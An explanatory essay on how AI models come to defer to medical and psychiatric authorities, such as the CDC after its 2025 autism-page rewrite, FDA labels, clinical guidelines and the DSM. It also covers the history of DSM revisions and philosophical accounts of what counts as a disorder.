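# Which medical and psychiatric authorities AI models should defer to when those authorities change

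## What does it mean for a model to defer to a medical authority?

Large language models are programs that answer questions in text, and many of those questions are about health. *CHIBE tested ChatGPT on measles vaccine questions* (Ross, 2026) reports that one in three adults seek health advice from AI chatbots. Models don't treat patients or run trials, so most of what they can offer on medicine comes from bodies that assess evidence and publish conclusions, such as guideline panels, drug regulators and public health agencies. A model defers to such a body when it adopts or passes on the body's position because the body holds it, without assessing the evidence itself. This works well enough while the bodies are sound and agree with one another, but they also revise their positions, and politicians sometimes take control of one.

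Suppose a clinic set up a chatbot with web search in early 2025, and its only instruction about vaccines was to follow the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). A parent asks whether vaccines cause autism. The chatbot finds the statement on the CDC's page that "there is no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", and answers no. In November 2025 the CDC rewrote the page. CIDRAP News' *After unprecedented autism-vaccine messaging change, scientists, advocates say CDC no longer trustworthy* quotes both versions, and the new one includes the statement that "studies have not ruled out the possibility that infant vaccines cause autism". The parent asks again and gets a different answer, although the clinic hasn't changed the instruction.

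The clinic in this example is invented, but both wordings are real. A model's answers sometimes change even when its instructions don't. *Curbside Chatbots* (Flathers, Noorily and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the mental health advice of 41 models, cites earlier research in which a model's recommendations for depression shifted while its prompt and its weights (the numbers set during training) stayed the same. Only five of the 41 models came in a dated version that the audit team could specify, and developers can update some of the others without notice.

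### Four routes into a model

A conversational model defers to medical authorities before anyone instructs it to, because it has learned from what they wrote and from what other people wrote repeating them. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, compared the training data of recent medical models and found that most of it was written material, such as publications and clinical guidelines (recommendations that professional or public bodies publish for diagnosing or treating a condition). The only models that had learned from treatments paired with patients' outcomes were a class of smaller ones that were trained on health records alone and couldn't handle language.

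A trained model doesn't update when an authority changes its position. Even a model trained after the change learns from years of older pages, news stories and copies along with the new statement. A saved copy of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), the version that reported no links between vaccine ingredients and autism, remains on the website of an American disability association, where a search engine or a training crawl can pick it up. Models are also weak at telling which advice is current, a problem that *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) sets out to measure.

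Developers then adjust the model through feedback. Human raters or a second model judge its answers, and training pushes it towards the ones they prefer. Those judgments rely on some authority. Kaul and Khurshid note that researchers testing medical models have asked clinicians which answer "better reflects the current consensus of the scientific and clinical community". If raters answered that question during training, the model would learn to follow the profession's consensus as they see it, which may differ from the government's position. In *Pediatricians and Health Departments Sidestep Trump's CDC on Vaccine Guidance*, Brown (2026) reported in August that many pediatricians say they can no longer direct families to the CDC as a trusted source. A pediatrician with that view would presumably give lower ratings to answers that use the CDC's new wording. Feedback would teach the model an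 agency's new position only if the raters accepted it and the developer ran another round of training.

A model can defer to medical authorities without naming any. KFF, a health policy research organisation, found that in 2023 ChatGPT cited specific agencies, such as the CDC or the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), only on COVID and vaccine questions. For most other health claims, it suggested consulting trusted sources without naming any.

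The most visible way to make a model defer to a medical authority is to give it written instructions, which can come from the developer, a business that deploys the model, or the person using it. When the authority changes its position, the instructions stay the same, and whether the model's answers change depends partly on what it can look up. Without web search, a clinic's chatbot trained before November 2025 would keep telling parents that the CDC finds no link between vaccines and autism. The science would be sound, but the chatbot would be attributing the statement to an agency that had withdrawn it.

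The remaining method is retrieval, which gives the model documents found by search when it answers. A change can reach the user within days, or as soon as the search index is updated. Some medical systems retrieve very narrowly. Kaul and Khurshid describe a part of AMIE, Google's research system for medical consultations, that searches only for clinical guidelines.

Kaul and Khurshid also show how narrow sourcing can lead to bad advice. An 87-year-old woman with heart failure had swollen feet, a side effect of her heart drug diltiazem, and was taking a diuretic, furosemide, for the swelling. Her physician stopped the diltiazem and reduced the furosemide. OpenEvidence, a commercial service that answers clinicians' questions from guidelines and similar documents, produced a plan it described as "guideline-directed" that increased the furosemide. They attribute this to the guidelines, which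 do not deal with side effects that doctors have mistaken for disease. A model restricted to a document will miss whatever the document omits, though one hand-picked case doesn't show how often this kind of error happens.

What a model learned in training can disagree with what it retrieves, so researchers have begun to test the two separately. *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (2026) compares answers from models that get only a clinical topic with answers from models that also get the old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline.

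### What the different bodies do

"Medical authority" covers bodies with quite different jobs. Two of the most important things they produce are classification manuals. The American Psychiatric Association publishes the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), and the World Health Organization (WHO) publishes the *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD).

| Kind of body | Example | What it issues | What a revision changes |
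|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a classification manual | American Psychiatric Association, for the DSM | Names and criteria for conditions | Which diagnosis a given set of symptoms gets |
| Guideline body | National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), in England | Recommendations for diagnosis and treatment | What counts as standard practice |
| Drug regulator | FDA | Approvals and product labels | What a manufacturer may sell, and for what use |
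| Public health agency | CDC | Advice and schedules for whole populations | What clinics and public programmes plan around |
| Professional association | American Academy of Pediatrics (AAP) | Advice and standards for its field | What its members are likely to tell patients |
| Legislature or court | A state legislature | Statutes or rulings | What doctors and patients may or must do |

Some organizations belong in more than one row. The WHO publishes the ICD and gives public health advice, and the American Psychiatric Association is a professional body that also owns the DSM. An instruction to follow the WHO is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the subject.

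Knowing a document's purpose also helps a model decide how far to defer to it. Kaul and Khurshid point out that an FDA label exists to put legal limits on the manufacturer's marketing, though it looks like a summary of the truth about a drug and developers have used labels that way. Several court opinions have held that labels do not set the standard of care, and labels leave out off-label use (prescribing a drug for something other than its approved purpose), which in some fields makes up 30 to 80% of all use. Clinical guidelines set general professional standards, but they do not bind doctors either. Following one may give a doctor a defence against a malpractice claim, but departing from one is not in itself malpractice. Kaul and Khurshid conclude that reasoning from guidelines can be "merely defensible rather than accurate".

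### Believing an authority and obeying one

Philosophers distinguish two kinds of authority, and the distinction matters in medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) illustrates it with a doctor's diagnosis and a speed limit. The diagnosis gives the patient a reason to believe something because the doctor has epistemic authority ("theoretical" authority in the encyclopedia), which belongs to people or bodies whose statements are good evidence of what is true. Practical authority is the standing to set rules that others must follow, even if the rules are unwise. A speed limit of 55 miles an hour gives drivers a reason to comply even if they think 60 would be better.

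The legal philosopher Joseph Raz's influential account of practical authority has two main parts. The first describes how an authoritative order changes a person's reasoning. A person weighs ordinary advice along with their other reasons, but an order from a genuine authority replaces some of those reasons, so the person stops weighing them and acts on the order. An employee told to do one task should not reconsider whether another would be more efficient, but may well refuse if the task is dangerous or immoral, because a manager's authority does not extend that far.

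The other part is Raz's test for when anyone has such authority at all, which he called the normal justification thesis. Under this test, you normally have reason to obey someone if you are likely to do better at what you already had reason to do by obeying them than by working it out yourself. A competent travel clinic easily passes the test for a traveller who wants to avoid malaria but knows nothing about which drugs work where.

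The philosophical anarchist Robert Paul Wolff rejected all this. He held that each person has a duty to act on their own moral judgement every time, so obeying an order because someone gave it always violates that duty. Raz in effect replies that following a better-placed judge can be the best way to act on one's own reasons. In *The Problem of Authority*, he conceded that many readers found his account implausible and that it may well look too thin. That thinness is rather useful for medical advice. The test is how well a body serves the people who follow it, so a famous name is not enough to pass. A body can also pass on one subject and fail on another, or pass for a layperson and fail for a specialist who knows more.

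The CDC's sentence about autism is a claim about evidence rather than an instruction, and its value depends on how the agency arrived at it. Debra Houry, formerly the CDC's chief medical officer, told CIDRAP News that the agency's scientists had no part in the change, while the health department defended it to CBS News as "gold standard science". The CDC's vaccine schedule is both a judgement about benefit and risk and a standard that public programmes and insurers use to coordinate, so it can still matter in practice to people who no longer trust that judgement. A model will miss this difference if it treats both the sentence and the schedule simply as "the CDC's position".

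### Three questions in one

Users rarely distinguish between what is true, what the official category or recommendation is, and what the law allows. Kaul and Khurshid discuss a case where the answers to these questions differ. A 28-year-old woman had gone into hospital nine times in a year with acute pancreatitis. Her doctors found no clear cause, but genetic testing showed a variant in one copy of her CFTR gene, which is involved in cystic fibrosis. She might ask a model, "Can I take ivacaftor for my pancreatitis?" Ivacaftor is a drug that acts on defective CFTR proteins.

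The drug might work. In the published report behind the case, it completely resolved the patient's pancreatitis, and weak, emerging evidence links perhaps 30 to 40% of unexplained pancreatitis to alterations of that gene or to things that affect it.

Officially, her use of the drug would be on-label if she had a full diagnosis of cystic fibrosis, for which the threshold is more than 60 millimoles of chloride per litre of sweat. She declined the sweat test, and without the diagnosis the use is off-label.

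American doctors may generally prescribe an approved drug for uses not on its label, and the label's legal limits apply to the company's marketing. A good reply to her would say separately that there is weak but real evidence the drug might help, that it is not officially approved for her condition, and that a doctor may prescribe it anyway.

A model can easily confuse what a drug's label says with whether the drug works for a patient. Kaul and Khurshid gave Google's Gemini the FDA label and had it run two automated checks that other researchers had used to validate exam questions about drugs. Both checks accepted "ineffective" as the correct answer for this patient, across three versions of Gemini. With the case report attached, Gemini chose the right option, "effective, with low certainty". Given the same report and an invented patient whose pancreatitis seemed to come from alcohol, it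 correctly judged that the drug would not work. Gemini could therefore reason about the drug, and the error came from using the label as the truth about treatment. A developer who used a check like that to reward answers would train the error into the next model.

The parent's question about autism can be split in the same way, into what the evidence shows and what the CDC's official position is. CIDRAP News counts 40 high-quality studies since 1998, by researchers from seven countries and covering 5.6 million people, and the AAP's president called their finding of no link between vaccines and autism "clear and unambiguous". The CDC's official position has differed from that finding since November 2025. Neither the finding nor the CDC's position establishes which vaccines a state requires for school.

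ChatGPT seems to have distinguished the evidence from the CDC's official position in an informal test published in October 2026 by CHIBE, a behavioural economics centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Ross reports that ChatGPT cited the CDC's two-dose schedule for measles vaccine and also answered that, on the best available evidence, the vaccine does not cause autism. The second answer departed from the CDC's position. Funk (2026), in *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*, reported that the agency's autism page, though edited again by July, still described the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" as not evidence-based. A few questions put to one product cannot show whether training text, feedback, instructions or retrieval produced ChatGPT's answers.

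### Two kinds of rule

Anyone who writes a medical instruction for a model must either name an authority for it to follow or spell out the content. Under a named-authority rule, the model follows whatever position the named organization currently holds, as at the invented clinic. The weakness of this rule is that the model adopts the organization's new positions as readily when they come from error or political capture (control by people who use the organization for ends other than its own) as when they come from better science.

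A rule close to this one is already in public use. Gounder's *I tested America.gov, the government's AI chatbot, on health questions* describes a service that the White House launched in September 2026, promising "simple answers only from official government sources". Its health answers cite agencies that report to Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and the CDC's new page echoes his views on vaccines and autism.

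A fixed-content rule states the medical content itself, as it stood on a given date. If the clinic had given its chatbot the CDC's text from December 2024, the chatbot would have given the same answer before and after the change. Such a rule goes out of date, and the model will repeat it with full confidence until someone notices and rewrites it. The old text would have protected parents in the autism case, but if the CDC had been correcting a real mistake that November, the chatbot would have kept repeating the mistake.

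Users also tell models which authorities to defer to, often without ranking them. Consumer Reports advises people to tell a chatbot to rely only on major medical institutions, government websites and studies in reputable journals. That advice was easy to follow when the three mostly agreed. A parent who uses it to ask about autism now sends the model to a government page and a medical literature that contradict each other, with no instruction about which to believe.

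## How and why have psychiatric diagnoses been added, changed and removed?

A chatbot that follows the DSM relies on a book that the American Psychiatric Association has revised about once a decade since 1952. Some of the changes came soon after new research, but in the best-known case the research had been in print for years before protesters made the association consider it.

### How a revision happens

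For DSM-5, published in 2013, the American Psychiatric Association appointed work groups of specialists to review the research on existing diagnoses and propose changes. It posted the draft criteria online for comment and ran field trials in which clinicians tested some of them with patients. Several internal committees then reviewed the proposals, and the association's assembly and board of trustees voted on the result. When psychologists asked for an independent review, the association's president, John Oldham, refused. Dx Revision Watch's *American Psychiatric Association rejects call for independent review of DSM-5 proposals* quotes him as saying that no outside organisation could match the expertise DSM-5 had assembled. He may well have been right, but his refusal left the association as the final judge of a manual it publishes.

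The DSM can also change between editions. Nitin Gogtay, deputy medical director of the American Psychiatric Association, explained on the association's podcast, *Mental Health Pathfinders*, that a standing committee has taken proposals from the field since DSM-5 appeared. In *Postpartum Psychosis and Diagnostic Sclerosis*, the psychiatrist Awais Aftab (2026) counts only one new diagnosis since 2013. He attributes this to a very heavy burden of evidence and to how easily insiders can veto a proposal.

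Postpartum psychosis is a severe illness that can begin soon after childbirth and carries a risk of suicide and infanticide. The risk of a first episode of psychosis or mania is about ten times higher in that period, and doctors have treatment plans specific to the condition. Specialists have proposed adding it to the DSM's chapter on bipolar disorders, partly because it responds so well to lithium and electroconvulsive therapy. Mirhom (2026) explains in *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?* that clinicians currently diagnose a mood disorder or brief psychotic disorder and add a note about when it began. A chatbot that relied on the DSM's list of diagnoses to tell a frightened husband that postpartum psychosis isn't a recognised illness would be making a dangerous mistake. Doctors recognise and treat the condition, and its absence from the list reflects how the American Psychiatric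 Association handles proposals.

The WHO drafts the ICD with expert groups, and its member states vote to adopt it at the World Health Assembly. Each country then decides when to switch to a new version and may modify the text. The assembly endorsed ICD-10 in 1990, but the United States didn't begin using its own version for diagnoses until October 2015. ICD-11 took effect internationally in January 2022, but an instruction to follow "the ICD" can still mean different lists in different countries.

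### The removal of homosexuality

The first DSM, in 1952, classified homosexuality as a "sociopathic personality disturbance", and the second, in 1968, as a "sexual deviation". *Out of DSM* (Drescher, 2015) traces this to the psychoanalysts who then had great influence on American psychiatry. Many followed Sandor Rado, who held that homosexuality was a phobic avoidance of the other sex caused by inadequate parenting. Their evidence came mostly from people who had sought treatment, and some other theories relied on studies of prisoners, so neither group was representative of gay people in general.

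In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a comparison of psychological test results from 30 gay men and 30 heterosexual men, none of whom were patients. The gay men showed no more signs of disturbance. Psychiatrists of the time believed that all gay men were severely disturbed, and a few healthy ones are enough to refute that. The study was too small, and its volunteers too selected, to establish how common mental illness is among gay men in general. Alfred Kinsey's surveys had also found homosexuality to be much more common than psychiatrists thought, although later estimates are nearer 1 to 4% than his 10%.

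American psychiatrists mostly ignored this work. In 1969, twelve years after Hooker's paper, a model built to follow the DSM would have told a gay man that he had a mental disorder.

Gay activists, who saw the diagnosis as a major source of stigma, disrupted the association's annual meetings in 1970 and 1971. According to *The weight of harm*, one of their targets was a talk by Nathaniel McConaghy on aversive conditioning. The protests led to a panel in 1971 where Frank Kameny and Barbara Gittings addressed psychiatrists. The next year they brought John Fryer, a gay psychiatrist who appeared in disguise as "Dr. H Anonymous" because he feared for his career.

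The association's Nomenclature Committee took up the question, with Robert Spitzer chairing a subcommittee on it. He reviewed the conditions in the manual and concluded that nearly all of them regularly caused distress or went with a general impairment in social functioning. Homosexuality in itself did neither, so the committee agreed that it wasn't a disorder. This definition of a disorder was new, and a sceptic could say that Spitzer had fitted it to the answer he wanted. But people could test it against other diagnoses, and Hooker's results were directly relevant to it.

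Other committees accepted the recommendation, and the board voted to remove the diagnosis on 15 December 1973 (Zachar and Kendler, 2012, *The removal of Pluto from the class of planets and homosexuality*). Psychoanalysts who objected petitioned for a referendum of the whole membership. In the 1974 referendum, 5,854 members backed the board and 3,810 opposed it, so the board had the support of 58% of the roughly 10,000 voters.

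Opponents have complained ever since that "science cannot be decided by a vote". Drescher replies that the opponents themselves asked for the vote, and that members voted on whether they favoured the board's decision, not on whether homosexuality was an illness. The complaint is partly right, because the 58% vote in favour measured opinion in the profession, and neither result would have strengthened or weakened Hooker's data.

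The removal was also a compromise. Spitzer and the association replaced the old diagnosis with "sexual orientation disturbance", for people whose same-sex attractions distressed them and who wanted to change. This preserved a justification for conversion therapy, and presumably for insurers to pay for it. DSM-III renamed the category "ego-dystonic homosexuality" in 1980. Critics asked whether people of colour who were unhappy about their race, or short people unhappy about their height, were mentally ill too. The association dropped the category in 1987.

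The WHO removed homosexuality itself from the ICD in 1990 but kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their sexual orientation until ICD-11. For about sixteen years before 1990, the ICD classified homosexuality itself as a disorder while the DSM did not.

### Checklists, and whether clinicians agree

Spitzer later edited DSM-III. The first two editions had grown out of lists that public mental hospitals used for their statistics, and their short descriptions left clinicians a lot of room to disagree. For example, psychiatrists in different countries differed widely over whom they diagnosed with schizophrenia. DSM-III gave explicit criteria for each disorder, often a list of symptoms with the minimum number a patient had to have and for how long. The historian Hannah Decker writes in *The six most essential questions in psychiatric diagnosis* that Spitzer also wanted to establish psychiatry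 firmly as part of medicine. His edition was more than three times the size of DSM-II and had dozens of new diagnoses.

Explicit criteria had already improved agreement in research, and this was the evidence for the checklists. One objection is that somebody has to choose the cut-offs. Asked about the five-symptom threshold for depression, Spitzer reportedly said that "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much".

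Researchers measure agreement between clinicians with a statistic called kappa, which allows for the agreement they would reach by chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance. Suppose two clinicians see the same 100 patients and each diagnoses depression in 30 of them. If they picked at random, they would still agree on about 58 patients, 9 with the diagnosis and 49 without. A kappa of 0.28 means they agree on about 70, but the second clinician confirms only about 15 of the first clinician's 30 diagnoses. At a kappa of 0.67, the second would confirm about 23.

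Those two kappas are the DSM-5 field trials' results for adult depression and post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). At 11 academic centres in the United States and Canada, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, in their usual way, without knowing of any earlier diagnosis. *DSM-5 Field Trials in the United States and Canada, Part II* (2013) reports usable results for 23 diagnoses, including these:

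| Diagnosis | Kappa | 95% interval | Rating in the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major neurocognitive disorder (dementia) | 0.78 | 0.68 to 0.88 | Very good |
| Autism spectrum disorder | 0.69 | 0.58 to 0.79 | Very good |
| PTSD | 0.67 | 0.59 to 0.75 | Very good |
| Bipolar I disorder | 0.56 | 0.45 to 0.67 | Good |
| Schizophrenia | 0.46 | 0.34 to 0.59 | Good |
| Alcohol use disorder | 0.40 | 0.27 to 0.54 | Good |
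| Major depressive disorder, adults | 0.28 | 0.20 to 0.35 | Questionable |
| Generalised anxiety disorder | 0.20 | 0.02 to 0.36 | Questionable |
| Mixed anxiety-depressive disorder, adults | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 | Unacceptable |

Some of the averages come from clinics with very different results. For bipolar I disorder, the kappa was 0.73 at the Mayo Clinic and 0.27 in San Antonio.

The ratings were controversial because psychiatric researchers had usually treated anything under 0.4 as poor. Before the results came out, Spitzer and two colleagues objected to lowering the standard, and their letter, *Standards for DSM-5 Reliability*, called it "taking a step backward". The trial team reasonably replied that the older, higher figures weren't directly comparable, because the DSM-IV trials had used carefully selected patients and structured interviews, and many of the groups in the DSM-III trials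 had fewer than six patients. Ordinary patients often have several conditions at once, and one clinician may diagnose all of them while another attributes every symptom to PTSD. The low figure for depression is therefore probably closer to what happens in a real clinic, and it doesn't show that the criteria had got worse, since the symptom list hadn't changed.

The American Psychiatric Association revised or withdrew the three diagnoses with unacceptable kappas (a measure of agreement between clinicians), according to Psychiatric News' *What We Learned From DSM-5 Field Trials*. It kept depression and generalised anxiety disorder, two of the diagnoses people are most likely to ask a chatbot about.

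A model can rely on the DSM for the criteria for depression, but a low kappa shows that it is much less certain whether a particular person meets them, even after a clinician has decided. *The Initial Field Trials of DSM-5*, an editorial published with the results, estimated that a third of patients in a general psychiatric practice might not get a reliable diagnosis from one interview, and urged clinicians to keep reassessing. A model that works from a few typed paragraphs has less information than the clinicians in the trials did. It still shouldn't talk a user out of a diagnosis because of a low kappa, since two clinicians can agree that somebody is ill and disagree about which disorder they have.

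Even a high kappa doesn't show that a diagnosis is valid. Doctors can agree on who has a fever even when the patients have different diseases. Psychiatrists in 1970 could presumably have agreed very reliably on which of their patients were gay, but that wouldn't have made homosexuality a disorder.

### Asperger's disorder

DSM-IV listed Asperger's disorder separately from autistic disorder, for people who had autistic social difficulties and narrow interests but no significant delay in early language or general intelligence. DSM-5 merged both into autism spectrum disorder, on the stated grounds that clinicians couldn't distinguish them consistently. In 2012, Catherine Lord and colleagues had compared diagnoses at 12 university clinics and found that the clinic a child went to predicted the diagnosis better than the child's own characteristics did.

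Families and advocates worried, with some evidence, that people would lose their diagnosis and the services that depended on it. When James McPartland and colleagues applied the draft criteria to older case records in 2012, only about a quarter of the people with Asperger's disorder qualified. The field trials were more reassuring. At one site, 23% of patients had an autism-type diagnosis under the old criteria and 24% under the new ones. At the other, Stanford, the share fell from 26% to 19%, but a new diagnosis, social communication disorder, accounted for most of the difference. Neither result is decisive, because the case records predated the new criteria and the trials covered two clinics and no children under six.

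The association addressed the worry partly by instructing clinicians, in DSM-5, to give the autism diagnosis to anyone with a well-established diagnosis of Asperger's disorder. Many people still say they have Asperger's, and a model would be wrong to correct them, because their difficulties are the same and only the name in their clinical records has changed.

### Grief

Under DSM-IV, clinicians were not supposed to diagnose major depression in the first two months after a loved one's death unless the person had particular signs of severity, such as suicidal thoughts. DSM-5 dropped this "bereavement exclusion". Its supporters argued that depression after a death looks much like depression after a divorce or a job loss, so the rule made an arbitrary exception and could keep bereaved people from treatment.

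Critics said that removing the bereavement exclusion would turn ordinary grief into an illness. Jerome Wakefield and colleagues had also reported in 2007 that reactions to bereavement and other losses were similar, but they concluded that the exclusion should be extended to divorce and job loss. Both sides could accept the data, but they disagreed about whether it was worse to miss depression in a bereaved person or to diagnose it in someone who was grieving normally. DSM-5 left that judgement to clinicians, with a note on telling grief from depression. Discussing the change in the collection *DSM-5*, the psychiatrist Florian Seemüller called the test-retest reliability of the criteria clinicians must use "very disappointing".

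In 2022 the association added prolonged grief disorder, the only new diagnosis in Aftab's count, for intense grief that persists and disrupts a person's life. Aftab grants that substantial research supported it, but he thinks it describes the wrong thing, because duration isn't the main problem with such grief. He also objects to the requirement that adults be bereaved for at least 12 months, which the association seems to have set because it feared a public backlash. ICD-11 requires six months. A widower who asks a chatbot about his grief after eight months could therefore qualify for the diagnosis under ICD-11 but not under the association's manual. The chatbot should give him both thresholds without implying that either marks a natural boundary.

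### Gender incongruence

ICD-10 listed "transsexualism" among the mental disorders. ICD-11, which the World Health Assembly adopted in 2019, replaced it with "gender incongruence", a lasting mismatch between a person's experienced gender and assigned sex. The WHO put the diagnosis in a new chapter on conditions related to sexual health because, it said, the condition wasn't a mental disorder and classifying it as one caused stigma. It kept a diagnosis so that people could still get medical care, which in many health systems requires a diagnostic code.

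Some of the evidence came from a study in Mexico City by Rebeca Robles and colleagues, who interviewed 250 transgender adults. Social rejection and violence predicted their distress and problems in daily life better than gender incongruence did. This echoes Spitzer's argument of 1973, but the participants were all patients at one clinic recalling their adolescence, so the study can't show that the same is true of all transgender people.

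Some critics objected that reducing stigma is a social aim and can't show where a condition belongs. Some transgender advocates supported the move but opposed keeping a diagnosis for children before puberty, who don't need medical treatment for it. The American Psychiatric Association kept "gender dysphoria" in the DSM and requires distress or impairment for the diagnosis. The chapter in which either manual places the diagnosis doesn't show which treatments help, including for minors.

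### The next manual

A model's training data may soon go out of date faster. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) announced five papers from a committee the association set up in 2024. The papers propose a four-part assessment covering the patient's circumstances and functioning, biological factors, diagnoses at different levels of detail, and symptoms such as anxiety that occur across many conditions. The biological part would start nearly empty. Jonathan Alpert, a vice chair of the committee, said on the association's podcast that psychiatry has no validated biomarkers except in Alzheimer's disease.

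The committee also wants a "living" manual, published online first. Gogtay said clinicians shouldn't have to wait 10 or 12 years between versions, but the committee hasn't decided how often it will update the manual. An instruction that quotes today's criteria would become outdated sooner under this plan, and a model without retrieval could be several updates behind.

The association's own publications have described the manual's name change inconsistently. Its January announcement suggested the name *Diagnostic and Scientific Manual*, which Gogtay called a proposal. By 16 May, the association's newspaper, Psychiatric News, reported in *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) that the manual "will be renamed". A chatbot that retrieved only the newspaper article would report the proposal as settled.

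Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Repeats Past Mistakes* (2026) makes a more basic criticism, that the committee has largely ignored validity, meaning whether the diagnoses correspond to anything real. Maria Oquendo, who chairs the committee, accepts that some aspects of the categories are "somewhat arbitrary" but thinks doctors need the categories because they have to decide whether to treat. Aftab, in *Examining APA's Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026), makes the more modest request that the manual state how strong the evidence is for each diagnosis and why each threshold is where it is. That would help an AI model a good deal, because the manual now lists schizophrenia and disruptive mood dysregulation disorder, a childhood diagnosis with a kappa of 0.25 in the trials, with the same apparent standing.

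### What caused the changes

Most of these revisions had more than one cause, and the causes are hard to weigh against each other.

| Change | New evidence | Changed values | Administrative need | Outside pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality removed, 1973 | Hooker and Kinsey, long ignored | Strong | Little for the removal itself | Decisive in timing |
| DSM-III checklists, 1980 | Better agreement with explicit criteria | Slight | Shared definitions for research | Doubts about psychiatry's medical standing |
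| Asperger's disorder merged, 2013 | Inconsistent labels between clinics | Slight | Consistent records | Mostly against the change |
| Bereavement exclusion dropped, 2013 | Similar depression after other losses | Which error is worse | Access to treatment | Mostly against the change |
| Prolonged grief disorder added, 2022 | Substantial research | Some | A recognised diagnosis for care | Fear of backlash affected the threshold |
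| Gender incongruence moved, 2019 | Distress linked to rejection and violence | Strong | A code for access to care | Advocacy for the move |

Outside pressure is a poor guide to whether a revision was sound. In 1973 it pushed the association towards better evidence on homosexuality, and a model that discounted every change made under pressure would have continued to classify homosexuality as an illness. In 2022, fear of such pressure seems to have led the association to set a diagnostic threshold with little research behind it.

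## Can an authority decide what counts as a disorder?

The American Psychiatric Association may have corrected a factual error when it removed homosexuality from the DSM in 1973, or it may have changed its view of what is bad for people. The difference matters because a model has good reason to defer to psychiatrists about how a condition develops and what relieves it, but much less reason to defer to them about how to live. Philosophers still disagree about how much calling a condition a disorder depends on facts and how much it depends on values.

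### Disorder as malfunction

The philosopher Christopher Boorse thinks that disease is entirely a matter of biology. Boorse (1977), in *Health as a Theoretical Concept*, built up his definition in four steps:

1. The comparison group, or reference class, is a natural class of organisms with a uniform functional design, namely an age group of one sex of a species.
2. A part's normal function is the contribution it typically makes, statistically, to its owner's survival and reproduction.
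3. Health is the readiness of every internal part to perform all of its normal functions, when the occasion arises, with at least typical efficiency.
4. A disease is a type of internal state that reduces one or more of these abilities below typical efficiency.

On this definition, whether a condition is a disease doesn't depend on whether anybody dislikes it. Humans normally make insulin but not vitamin C, so being unable to make insulin is a disease and being unable to make vitamin C isn't. Cowpox is a disease even in someone it protects from smallpox.

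Tooth decay is a problem for Boorse's account of health as typical function, because nearly everyone gets it but doctors still regard it as a disease. He added a clause to cover limits on function that come from the environment. *What is it to be healthy* (Kingma, 2007) raises the harder problem of how to choose the reference class. If unusually heavy drinkers had a class of their own, the livers typical of heavy drinkers would count as healthy. Nobody would accept that, but statistics alone can't show which groups to compare.

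Boorse also concedes that the cut-off for "typical efficiency" is a convention. He thinks this rarely matters, because most diseases involve deficits that are unusual by any reasonable standard. It probably matters more for depression, where requiring four symptoms instead of five would change who gets the diagnosis.

Even if Boorse is right, it doesn't follow that a disease is bad for the person who has it. In *On the Distinction between Disease and Illness*, Boorse (1975) reserved the word "illness" for a disease that is serious enough to incapacitate and is therefore undesirable for the person, entitles them to special treatment and excuses behaviour that people would normally criticise. He suggested that homosexuality might be a disease without being an illness. He argued that one normal function of sexual desire is to promote reproduction, but that the only good reason for a gay man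 to want heterosexual desires would be that they'd make him happier, and anyone who claimed that would need evidence.

This also explains why people seldom argue about whether kidney failure is bad. A working kidney helps with almost anything a person might want to do. Desires and moods aren't neutral in that way, since they shape what the person wants.

Jerome Wakefield, the critic of the DSM's treatment of grief, agrees with Boorse that a disorder requires a malfunction but doesn't think a malfunction is enough. Wakefield (2014), in *The Biostatistical Theory Versus the Harmful Dysfunction Analysis, Part 1*, defines a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. An internal mechanism must fail to do what evolution selected it to do, which is how he understands biological function, and the failure must harm the individual. The definition therefore combines a factual claim about the mechanism with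 a value judgement about harm. For example, some people are born with the organs of the chest and abdomen in mirror image. Wakefield infers that a mechanism failed during their development, but he says people with the pure form of the condition have no disorder because it doesn't harm them.

Wakefield thinks Robert Spitzer reasoned this way in the 1970s. Spitzer never settled whether homosexuality involved a dysfunction. He argued that homosexuality did no harm, because people increasingly valued sexual relationships for mutual satisfaction rather than reproduction. He later described the dispute as one about "a value judgment about heterosexuality". Wakefield admits that Spitzer was inconsistent in counting social disapproval as a harm when he discussed other unusual sexual interests but not when he discussed homosexuality.

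Harmless skin conditions are a problem for Wakefield's view that a disorder must be harmful. Boorse (2024), in *Wakefield's Harm-Based Critique of the Biostatistical Theory*, points out that dermatology textbooks and the ICD list warts and cherry angiomas (small red spots made of blood vessels) as diseases, even though the textbooks also call them harmless. Wakefield has an angioma on his abdomen and insists that it isn't a disorder. Boorse seems to have the stronger argument about how doctors use the word. Wakefield's definition fits psychiatry better, because many DSM diagnoses have required significant distress or impairment since DSM-IV. Boorse concludes that, if so, psychiatry and the rest of medicine are using different concepts.

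### Disorder as a judgement about a life

The psychiatrist Thomas Szasz (1960) argued in *The Myth of Mental Illness* that there is no such thing as mental illness, and so psychiatry has no diseases of its own. Damage to the nervous system can explain a gap in someone's field of vision, but he argued that it can't explain a belief, whether in Christianity, in Communism or in the idea that one's organs are rotting and one's body is already dead. In *Myth of mental illness 50 years later*, he said that he had also wanted to deny that involuntary psychiatric treatment was morally legitimate.

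Postpartum psychosis is a difficult case for Szasz. A woman with no history of delusions may develop them soon after giving birth and lose them again on lithium, and converts to Communism don't follow that pattern. He could reply that she must have a brain disease, and therefore not a mental one. But then he is only restricting the word "disease" to conditions with a known bodily basis, and the philosopher Lawrie Reznek, whom Boorse quotes, objects that anyone is free to invent a private language. This doesn't undermine Szasz's point about coercion, which is that a diagnosis doesn't by itself justify locking a patient up.

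Rachel Cooper, also a philosopher, accepts that people have mental disorders but denies that biology can define them. Cooper (2002), in *Disease*, sets three conditions, and a disease must meet all of them:

- It is a bad thing for the person to have.
- We consider the person unlucky to have it.
- Doctors could potentially treat it.

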